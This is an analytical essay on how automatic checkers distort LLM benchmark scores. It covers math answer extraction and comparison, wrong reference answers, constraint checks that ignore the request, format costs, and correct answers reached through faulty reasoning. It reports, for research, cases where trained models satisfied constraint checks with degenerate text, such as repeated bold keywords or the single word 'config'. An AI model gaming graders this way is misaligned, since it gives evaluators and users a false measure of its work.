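Higher scores don't prove that the new checker was better, since a program that passed every response would have raised them further. Math-Verify's documentation has the same problem, because it ranks three checkers by the scores they give on MATH: 8.02% for an older evaluation program, 12.88% for Qwen's checker and 13.28% for Math-Verify. Hugging Face does not say whether people confirmed a sample of the new passes. Still, most of the increase probably came from correct answers. When Huang and colleagues tested Math-Verify on four sets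 of mathematics problems, between 98.8% and 99.9% of the responses it passed were correct.

### One set of responses, three scores

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, separates the effect of extraction from that of comparison. In its experiment, Qwen3-8B answered each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, eight times. The prompt told the model to end with a line reading "Answer:" followed by its answer, but the model often only boxed its answer, as it had learned to do in training. Three checkers each scored these 4,000 responses, then 4,000 more from a version of the model trained to write shorter solutions.

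| Checker | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500, after training for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only, string comparison | 18.55% | 5.00% | 84.97% |
| "Answer:" line or box, string comparison | 78.15% | 73.33% | 85.70% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 75.83% | 93.00% |

Extracting the answer from inside the box added almost 60 points on MATH-500. Replacing string comparison with Math-Verify added another 18, because string comparison treats equivalent answers as different when they are written differently, such as 0.5 and 1/2 or x² − 2x + 1 and (x − 1)². The same replacement added only 2.5 points on AIME, where answers are whole numbers, so the comparison method matters most when correct answers can take many forms.

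The choice of checker can reverse the result of comparing a model before and after training, as the last column shows. Training for brevity raised accuracy by 66 points under the first checker but lowered it by more than 3 points under Math-Verify. The training had mostly changed how the model wrote its answers. It wrote simpler fractions, which the string comparison could match, and more often gave its answer only on the "Answer:" line. With the settings used, Math-Verify could not extract some answers from that line, such as the name "Evelyn". When the evaluators added a second extraction pass for these cases, the trained model's score rose by 3.23 points, almost to the level of the untrained model's.

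### Testing checkers with known equivalents

Xin's September 2026 audit tested checkers without using any model's responses. Xin started with 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were written for the test and the rest came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. A program then rewrote the answers in 43 ways. Many of the rewrites could not change the value, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction. If a checker rejected one of these, it had made a mistake, and no human judge was needed to confirm it.

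The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, two of which were Math-Verify with different extraction settings.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 50.3% |
| String, then numeric, then SymPy comparison | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | 74.1% |

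With LaTeX extraction, for example, Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The three-stage checker was right whenever it returned a verdict on an equivalent rewrite, but it returned none for 12.7% of them because it could not read the input. Unreduced fractions caused about half of those failures.

The string normaliser, the simplest program, has the highest acceptance rate partly because of how Xin counted. The percentages leave out forms that a checker's designers never meant it to handle. For the string normaliser, these were sets and unreduced fractions, 2,696 cases in all, and it rejected every one. If they counted as failures, its acceptance rate would be about 87%, level with the three-stage checker.

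Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, but the audit tested them separately, whereas Hugging Face's documentation says that the default uses both kinds of extraction together. The documentation also says that the program may extract nothing if LaTeX is not inside markers such as dollar signs or `\boxed{}`. When a model boxes its answer and ends the sentence with a full stop, the full stop normally falls outside the box and does not affect the result. Real responses are therefore likely to trigger fewer of these failures than the audit's bare strings did. Xin also notes that models do not produce the 43 rewrites equally often, so the acceptance rates cannot be converted into an effect on any model's score.

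### How often checkers reject correct responses

To measure how often checkers make mistakes on responses written by models, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o labelled each response as equivalent to the reference answer or not. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

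The table gives the recall of three checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Their precision on mathematics was about 99% or higher. The last column comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
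| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper highlights an average recall of 86%, which matches VERL's average over the four mathematics datasets. VERL relies mainly on string matching. The other two checkers, which can interpret LaTeX, average 92% and 93%. On the general questions, where answers are less uniform, even the best checker rejected two in five correct answers.

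Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only strong models solve, whose answers are harder to match. One problem was to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is the number of ways to choose 4 corners from n, written `C_n^4`. A model multiplied this out and gave the equivalent n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, but the program marked it wrong. Another model gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. A program that strips the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785, and the difference is larger than any sensible tolerance.

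In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. They then examined about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that a program called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models reviewed these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The share was over half for problems from one source, a collection of Chinese school mathematics. The models' judgments look reliable, since a manual check of 200 of these responses found only one mistake. Correct answers were most commonly rejected because the response or the reference answer contained ordinary language, followed by formatting and differences of notation.

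### Why the error rates differ

Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the responses a checker rejected were correct. In their abstract, they write that "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives", but the figure is a share of rejected responses, not of all responses. This percentage depends heavily on how good the model is. Huang and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of correct responses that a checker rejects.

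If a checker with 86% recall and no false positives grades 1,000 responses, of which 100 are correct, it rejects 14 correct responses and all 900 wrong ones, so 1.5% of the rejected responses are correct. If 900 are correct, the same checker rejects 126 correct responses and all 100 wrong ones, so the share rises to 56%.

A rough calculation suggests that the two studies' results are consistent. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of them, including 87,000 that were correct. If it accepted the other 774,000 and all of those were correct, its recall was about 90%, within the range that Huang and colleagues found. The true figure is somewhat different because some responses had no boxed answer and Xu and colleagues left them out of the count of rejections.

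*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, gives the counts needed to calculate both measures for one checker. A rule-based program scored 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, and a model judge reviewed every answer the program rejected.

| | Judged correct | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the rules | 739 | 0 (assumed) |
| Rejected by the rules | 1,753 | 4,228 |

The rules rejected 5,981 answers, of which 1,753 (29.3%) were correct. Those 1,753 made up 70.3% of the 2,492 correct answers. An author could honestly report either percentage as the rate of false negatives. Qwen3-8B scored 11.0% with the rules alone and 37.1% with the rules and the judge together.

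Studies also differ in which failures they include. Xu and colleagues examined only rejected responses with a boxed answer, so their 38.5% figure leaves out responses that failed because they had no box. Missed extraction was the largest source of error in the Qwen3-8B experiment. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes 1,682 of 63,876 responses because the response was cut short, generation ended in an error, or the program could not read the reference answer. An evaluator who counted these as failures would report slightly lower accuracy for the same models.

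The choice of problems probably matters more than any of these details. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, close to the results for mathematics above. Recall is much lower on science questions and on problems with several acceptable forms of answer, so a checker's measured recall on school mathematics is a poor predictor of its recall elsewhere.

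### When the reference answer is wrong

These measurements of precision don't show whether the reference answers are correct. Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to compare each response with the reference answer, not to solve the problem. If the reference is wrong, passing a response that repeats the mistake counts as correct, and so does rejecting a response with the right answer. A checker could therefore have perfect precision by this measure and still give wrong verdicts.

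Mistakes in reference answers are common even in old, heavily used benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports errors in about 5% of GSM8K. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score 95%, and a model can score higher only by giving some wrong answers that match. Differences between models near that ceiling are hard to interpret. Some of the remaining failures are still real mistakes by the models. The same paper found such mistakes by leading models on several benchmarks that had been cleaned so that a perfect score was possible. Researchers who know that reference answers contain errors often dismiss the last few failures on an old benchmark as noise, which is too generous to the models.

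*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds mistakes from GSM8K in later benchmarks whose designers reused its material and assumed the original labels were correct. In some cases, one wrong label reappears in many generated variants of the same problem.

Harder benchmarks are more difficult to check because few people can solve the problems. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, many of which take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135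 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. Not all of these errors were wrong reference answers, since a faulty problem statement can also make the stored answer useless.

Scores rose after the correction, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's AI news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This would be expected if most of the errors had denied credit to every model that solved the problem. A benchmark with many wrong answers may therefore still rank models fairly well while giving a badly wrong measure of what they can do.

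A benchmark can have errors in both its grading program and its problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found faults affecting two problems in the hardest tier. The grading program had rejected correct answers to one problem from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the statement of the other problem was wrong. The tier had about 50 problems, so each was worth around 2 percentage points.

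One way to find wrong reference answers is to look for problems on which models disagree with them. In *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark whose problems are written by the competing models, any answer that differs from the author's triggers a review. The reviewer receives the problem, the author's answer and all the solutions. If the problem has no single well-defined answer, the reviewer discards it. Otherwise, the reviewer selects the correct answer, which becomes the reference. This method should catch many mistakes, but it can't catch a wrong answer that every solver shares with the author, because no disagreement triggers a review.

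### Reading an accuracy figure without its checker

Readers may not be able to tell how answers were compared even if they know which software was used. The documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library describes a checker for MATH that uses symbolic comparison if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise strips the spaces and compares strings. Two people running the same code could therefore get different scores. The version of Math-Verify matters too, and piwheels' *math-verify* page lists 17 releases between January 2025 and January 2026.

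A useful report would state the prompt, the extraction rule, the comparison method and its tolerance, the library version, and what happened to responses that the program could not read. *Auditing the Judge* states much of this in a few lines. Its GSM8K check compares numbers. Its MATH check normalises LaTeX and accepts numeric equality only for plain numbers. The paper notes that this rule misses some equivalent forms, so readers can tell that its MATH accuracy figures are probably a little low.

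When a report gives no such details, a reader can still roughly estimate the true share of correct final answers by dividing the score by the recall, provided that extraction worked and false positives were rare. A mathematics score of 70% would mean that about 74% of the answers were correct if the recall was 95%, and about 81% if it was 86%. This range is wider than many gaps between rival models, so a difference of a few points between two reports may come entirely from their checkers. If extraction failed, the score is almost useless as a measure of mathematical ability. Qwen3-8B scored 18.55% on responses of which a better checker marked at least 95% correct, and a reader who saw only the lower figure could not have detected the error.

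## Responses that obey the constraints but do not answer the request

Yoon and colleagues write a constraint checker as v(c, y), a function of the constraint c and the response y that does not take the request as input. Shuffling the requests in IFEval while leaving the constraints and responses in place would change almost none of the verdicts.

There are a few exceptions. Some constraints tell the model to repeat the request, so the program needs the request's text to check the copy. In some of IFBench's custom prompts, such as one that asks for the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50, the constraint is the whole task, and a program can check the answer directly.

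Within these limits, the programs check constraints accurately. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic verdicts with those of three expert annotators on 1,000 constraints. The scripts agreed with the annotators on every length and keyword constraint, and on 99.8% of the formatting constraints.

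Nothing in v(c, y) tests whether the text makes sense, either. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its daily profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and four more keywords, including "shoulder". A model they had trained on constraint checks repeated the keywords in bold and included no calculation. With enough repetitions, that text meets all four constraints.

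### Quality with and without the constraint

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured both constraint satisfaction and response quality for current frontier models on IFBench. For constraint satisfaction, they used the benchmark's loose prompt-level score. For response quality, they averaged ratings from three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which rated each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request. The judges' instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

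Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. To test whether the models that satisfied more constraints were simply worse at answering questions, Yoon and colleagues also gave models the requests without the constraints. All the models in this comparison then scored high on quality. Adding the constraints lowered quality, and the largest drops were among the models with the highest constraint satisfaction. If this tendency is general, a buyer who picks the top model in an IFBench ranking will tend to get one whose answers lose the most quality when a prompt contains constraints.

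The clearest case is DeepSeek V4 Pro's response "No. 0 1 2 3 4.", where the requirement to include exactly five numbers lowered the rating from 9.33 to 2.00. An explanation can meet that requirement and lose almost nothing, so the constraint does little to justify the response.

The link between compliance and judged quality was less uniform in Pyatkin and colleagues' earlier comparison, where it was positive for Tülu 3 70B and negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. These correlations describe each model's own responses, while Yoon and colleagues compared different models, so both results can be true. A model may follow constraints and answer well on easy prompts but do both badly on hard ones, which produces a positive correlation, and still give worse answers on average than a model that follows fewer constraints. The earlier comparison does show that following constraints need not make answers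 worse in every model.

### What the judges were missing

The finding depends on ratings by models, whose reliability is a separate question. The judges also rated each response against the request alone. Their instructions, which Yoon and colleagues took from Pyatkin and colleagues, mention "how well it conforms to the constraints", but the prompt that followed did not include the constraint. For example, one IFBench constraint is to write each word on a new line. A judge given a recipe in that form has no information that the user asked for it, and may well rate it lower.

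Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested for a similar bias. They asked models to write in LaTeX and had a judge rate the results with the markup and after it was removed. GPT-5 nano's quality score, 61.7% when it could write freely, fell by 4.8 points with the markup and by 4.0 after it was removed. For Qwen3-8B, the falls were 13.7 and 10.1 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the writing rather than its appearance. This test requires removing the format, which is easy with LaTeX markup but impossible with a summary in which each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

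The link between obedience and lower quality could also arise without any neglect by the models. Suppose that meeting a constraint always costs an answer d points of quality, whichever model writes it, and that a response that ignores the constraint loses nothing. A model that would score Q₀ on the requests alone, and that meets the constraint in a share s of prompts, then has an average quality of

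Q₀ − sd.

With Q₀ = 9 and d = 2, a model that meets half its constraints scores 8.0 and one that meets 80% scores 7.4. The model that meets more constraints has the lower quality and the larger drop, as in Yoon and colleagues' results, although both models wrote the best answers that the constraints allowed. The other model scores higher only because it met fewer of the constraints that make a good answer harder to write.

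### Constraints that conflict with the request

The size of d depends on the constraint. Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types concern copying. One reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." Another requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not to answer it. A model that obeys either one exactly passes the check, but a judge given the request without the constraint should score the response about 1 out of 10. If such constraints appeared in 5% of prompts, roughly their share of the types, and cut the score from 9 to 1, they would lower a fully obedient model's average by 0.4 points. These constraints force the model to choose between answering the request and obeying the constraint, which Pyatkin and colleagues' manual check was meant to prevent.

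Other constraints allow an answer, but not a good one. Pyatkin and colleagues imagine a recipe for tiramisu that uses no word more than once. "Sugar" and "the" can each appear only once, which makes it hard to say when to add the sugar and what to do with it. Banning whitespace damages a long explanation just as much, while requiring the response to start with a verb does almost no harm.

When a constraint conflicts with the rest of a request, what a model should do depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a tiramisu recipe without repeated words is probably playing a game, and might prefer an odd recipe that follows the rule to a good one that breaks it. Someone who asks for a 50-word summary of a contract would rather have 55 accurate words than 50 useless ones, unless a form cuts the text off at 50. Pyatkin and colleagues think a model should do the task as well as it can within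 the constraint. A pass-or-fail score gives no credit for coming close, so a good recipe that repeats one word scores the same as a recipe that ignores the rule, and the surest way to score well is to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe's quality.

Two kinds of loss therefore need separating. Let Q₀ be the quality of the model's answer to the request alone, Q the quality of its constrained answer, and Q\* the best quality that any response could reach while meeting the constraint. Then

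Q₀ − Q = (Q₀ − Q\*) + (Q\* − Q).

The first bracket is the loss caused by the constraint, and the second is the loss caused by the model. Yoon and colleagues' frontier comparison measures only their sum. For the response with five numbers, Q\* is close to Q₀, so nearly all of the 7.33 points lost are due to the model. For "ignore all other requests", Q\* is about 1, so the loss is due to the constraint.

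One way to estimate Q\* is to look for better responses that also pass. Yoon and colleagues' training experiments include an example. A model was asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training on constraint checks, it wrote a three-sentence explanation that passed, and a judge rated it 7 out of 10. After training, it wrote only "config", which also passed but was rated 1. The constraint was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference in ratings. A similar comparison between frontier models would use only prompts on which both models passed, and would show the judges the constraint as well as the request.

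### Constraints that the model's own answer already met

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, came closer to a fair comparison by choosing constraints that should not make a task harder. They used mathematics problems, questions that require several facts, and programming tasks, and kept only those that each model had solved. They then derived five constraints from the model's own correct response, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure, and added them to the task. For instance, if the model had solved a problem with two linear equations, the new prompt might require two linear equations. In a manual check of 200 constraints, 195 were consistent with the original response.

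Let M(x) be the model's response to task x, let C be the constraints derived from that response, and let J be 1 if a response solves the task and 0 if it does not. Their measure, SustainScore, is the average of

J(M(x with C added))

over the tasks for which J(M(x)) = 1. A model that the constraints never disturbed would score 100%. The table sets it beside each model's instruction-level IFEval score.

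| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Multi-fact questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

The models' IFEval scores differ by less than 4 points, but the share of programming tasks they could still solve ranges from 38.2% to 92.6%. In a separate mathematics test, eight models had to include 1 to 16 keywords. They satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of this decline came with the first five keywords.

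Part of this loss would have occurred without constraints. Qi and colleagues also rewrote the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without changing their meaning. They found that six models still solved about 95% of the problems they had originally solved after this rewriting, and about 89% after constraints were added. The loss from rewriting is about half the loss from constraints, though they call it negligible. A model that solved a borderline problem once may fail it after any change of wording. Because the measure includes only problems the model had already solved, it counts all of these failures but no new successes. This effect may account for all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.3% loss on mathematics.

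The answer-matching programs probably also added to the loss. Qi and colleagues read 50 failed responses and found two main types of error. In some responses, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it reached the right solution but left out a unit, departed from the expected answer format or missed a boundary case in its code. Many in this second group were correct answers that the program could not match, so the score overstates how badly the responses would have served a user.

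In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided the selection problem by comparing total pass rates. They wrote 30 coding instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. For each task, a language model then selected five suitable instructions that did not contradict one another. Unit tests of the code's output measured whether it worked, so the result did not depend on a judge's taste.

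With five instructions, the average pass rate over 31 models fell by 5.85% on one set of tasks and 6.61% on the other. These are relative changes, so a model that had passed half the tests would now pass about 47%. The effect varied between models and tasks, and Claude 4 Opus improved by about 2% on everyday programming but lost about 9% on contest problems. When the instructions arrived one at a time, as a user's corrections might, the average loss on everyday programming rose to 9.31%. These losses are much smaller than most of those for code in the table. They are also the better guide to what a programmer would notice, because tasks a model newly solves offset those it newly fails.

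### The cost of a required format

A check for valid JSON does not test whether the answer inside is correct. Lee and colleagues measured how asking ten models for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX affected their answers. They used a model judge to score competition mathematics, because a matching program missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup and made the loss in accuracy look larger than it was.

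All six models with downloadable weights lost accuracy on average. Of the 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format.

Developers can also enforce a format with grammar-constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%. When the models could answer freely, accuracy was 61.5%. A score based only on format would have risen by more than 36 points without any gain in accuracy.

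GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when XML output was enforced. It sometimes produced valid XML with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." in the answer field instead of a result. Its accuracy held up when JSON was enforced, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the developer had trained the model on JSON and that the skill did not transfer to XML.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request for a format and little to its enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes more of it to enforcement. Asking three open models for JSON lowered their scores only slightly, but enforcing the grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The study used 200 grade-school problems from GSM8K, which may explain why asking for JSON had so little effect.

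In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that the effect of requesting JSON depended on problem difficulty. The request changed four models' accuracy by at most 4 points on GSM8K, but two of them lost about 30 points or more on the hardest problems in MATH. The JSON prompt was long and asked for several fields, such as known values, an approach and verified steps, so Fan added a control prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

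| Model | Step-by-step answer | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose prompt accounts for 8 or 9 points of the two weaker models' losses, and the format for the rest. Much of Haiku's loss came from responses that ran out of tokens, so a larger token limit would have prevented that part. GPT-4o mini's loss remained even with four times the limit. Stronger models may show the effect on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on AIME competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% under JSON, although this is a difference of only 7 problems in 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which is consistent with format reducing accuracy mainly when a task is near the limit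 of a model's ability.

Most of the loss in these experiments was avoidable. When Fan had the models solve the problem first and then write the JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini about 87%. Lee and colleagues obtained a similar recovery with two separate calls to the model. The models could therefore give correct answers in the required format, but they had difficulty solving the problem and formatting the answer at the same time.

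### Ratings by people

Human ratings of constrained writing are scarce. *CS4* (2024) found that stories became less coherent as the number of constraints grew, but its judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Frankentext* (2025), Pham, Russell and colleagues used both human and model raters to test a more extreme constraint. They gave models a story prompt and 1,500 random paragraphs from published books, and told them to write about 500 words, copying 90% of the text word for word from those paragraphs.

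GPT-4.1 judged all of the models' ordinary stories coherent, but only 81% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories and 42% of GPT-5's under the copying constraint. Yet the human raters, who compared 20 pairs of stories, consistently preferred the constrained ones for plot, creativity, development and language, though they also complained of abrupt shifts in tone and uneven grammar. The result shows that coherence can fall while overall quality rises, so a single quality rating may hide a loss of coherence. It does not show that constraints improve writing in general, since these stories borrowed most of their sentences from human authors and went through up to three rounds of editing.

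Zhao and colleagues' human ratings bear more directly on whether obeying constraints makes answers less helpful. Three professional linguists rated 200 responses on a five-point scale without knowing which of four prompting methods had produced each one. Zhao and colleagues' own method adds instructions meant to reconcile conflicting constraints. With GPT-4o, it raised the rating for constraint adherence from 3.21 to 4.29 and for helpfulness from 4.15 to 4.37. For both models tested, the four methods ranked in the same order on adherence as on helpfulness.

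The gain in helpfulness is small, and the study did not include answers to the same requests without constraints, so it cannot show how much the constraints reduce helpfulness. The gain is still evidence against the idea that a model must be less helpful to obey constraints. The linguists rated responses to whole instructions, including the constraints, so they may have considered an answer more helpful because it obeyed them. Yoon and colleagues' judges could not have done this because they were never given the constraint. This may explain some of the difference between the two results. The rest may come from the models, since GPT-4o is much older than the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested.

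## Correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning

A correct final answer gives the user what a mathematics problem asked for, so answer matching avoids the main weakness of constraint checks. However, the program ignores the working that leads to the answer. Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible area of a triangle with a perimeter of 12, and the reference answer is 4√3. A model writes:

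> The area is largest when the triangle is equilateral. Each side is then 4, so the area is (√3/4) × 4² = 4√3.

The answer is correct, but the response assumes the part that needed proving, which is that no other triangle has a larger area. A valid argument takes a few more lines. Call the sides a, b and c. Half the perimeter is 6, so Heron's formula gives

area² = 6(6 − a)(6 − b)(6 − c).

The three brackets are positive and add up to 6. The product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so here it is at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The squared area is therefore at most 48, and the area is at most √48 = 4√3.

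Assuming that the best case is the symmetrical one often gives the right answer, but not always. If a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 3, setting them all to 1 makes a²b + b²c + c²a equal to 3, but setting them to 2, 1 and 0 makes it 4. An answer check detects the assumption only in problems where it leads to a wrong answer.

### Six routes to the right number

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions with correct final answers but faulty reasoning into six types. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers, and the problems came from four benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500. An automated step proposed the types, and four human annotators analysed the solutions.

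| Route to the right answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A step whose conditions the model did not check | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| A rule inferred from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| A "miracle step" | Writing x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
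| An unproved assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| An error that cancels out | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults differ in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for dividing by x without checking that x is nonzero, since the rest of the solution stands, but a miracle step (an unjustified jump to the answer) leaves almost nothing to give credit for. A single figure for "faulty reasoning" counts both kinds together, and the mildest-looking type is the most common.

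One response can contain several of these faults. In an example from the paper, the task was to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. After two failed attempts, the model proposed the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It tested the pair only at n = 1, and its argument that no other pair works contained an algebra mistake that did not affect the answer.

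A model can also infer a rule from cases by computing them. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a report on their evaluation platform MathArena, warn that the limit of a sequence can be easy to find if the sequence converges quickly and its terms are easy to compute. A model can then work out a few terms and recognise the number they approach. Since August 2026, MathArena has let models run code on its research problems, which reflects how people use them but also makes it easier to find answers this way.

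### Remembered answers

A model can also reproduce an answer from its training data. To test this, Mang and colleagues made their model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had used a miracle step, and 63% of those where its reasoning had other faults. Mang and colleagues infer that memorisation probably contributes, because a model that has memorised the answer can jump to it when its derivation fails.

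The experiment shows that the model could often reach the answer without written reasoning, but not that it had memorized the answer. For an AIME problem whose answer is 540, nine of the 13 model candidates listed in the paper are multiples of 60, including 600, 1,200, 900 and 480. This pattern looks more like informed guessing about the kind of number to expect than recall of the answer. Mang and colleagues object that guessing should be much less successful on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions, yet the model did about equally well there. The comparison between 83% and 63% is weaker evidence because the sample contained only 21 miracle steps.

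Other evidence comes from comparing old problems with new ones. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) found that three models scored lower on competition problems released after their training data ended. Memorisation would explain this, but so would the newer problems being harder. MathArena writes new problems each month from recent research papers, and Dekoninck and colleagues report that models nearly always do about as well on editions published before their release as on later ones. Memorised answers are therefore a much greater concern for scores on AIME 2024 than for scores on last month's problems.

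A model can also give a correct answer by remembering it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research. A proof recalled from a textbook is still valid, though it is weak evidence that the model could have found the proof itself. If the model recalls only a number, it has given no argument for its answer.

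### How often the reasoning was sound

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 146 competition problems that require a final answer. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed the reasoning in each solution in three rounds, with a different reviewer each time. They counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

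| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of online problems | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (39.7%) |

Only 49.6% of the correct answers came with sound reasoning, and none of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems did. Many IMO problems ask for all the numbers or functions with some property. A contestant can often find an obvious solution such as f(x) = x in minutes, but earns most of the marks for proving that there are no others. Answer matching gives full credit for the correct answer even without that proof.

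As with constraints, a failed check was more informative than a passed one. All 58 sound solutions in this sample had correct answers, so every wrong answer came from unsound reasoning. Unsound reasoning also produced half of the correct answers.

Both models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger models appear to produce fewer of these solutions. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had come from faulty reasoning, then gave them to four leading models of 2025. They found faults in 12 of 25 solutions by o4-mini, 11 of 26 by Claude Sonnet 4, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 of 29 by GPT-5. These problems were unusually likely to elicit faulty solutions, so the rates are too high to apply to a whole benchmark, but the difference between o4-mini's 48% and GPT-5's 14% suggests progress.

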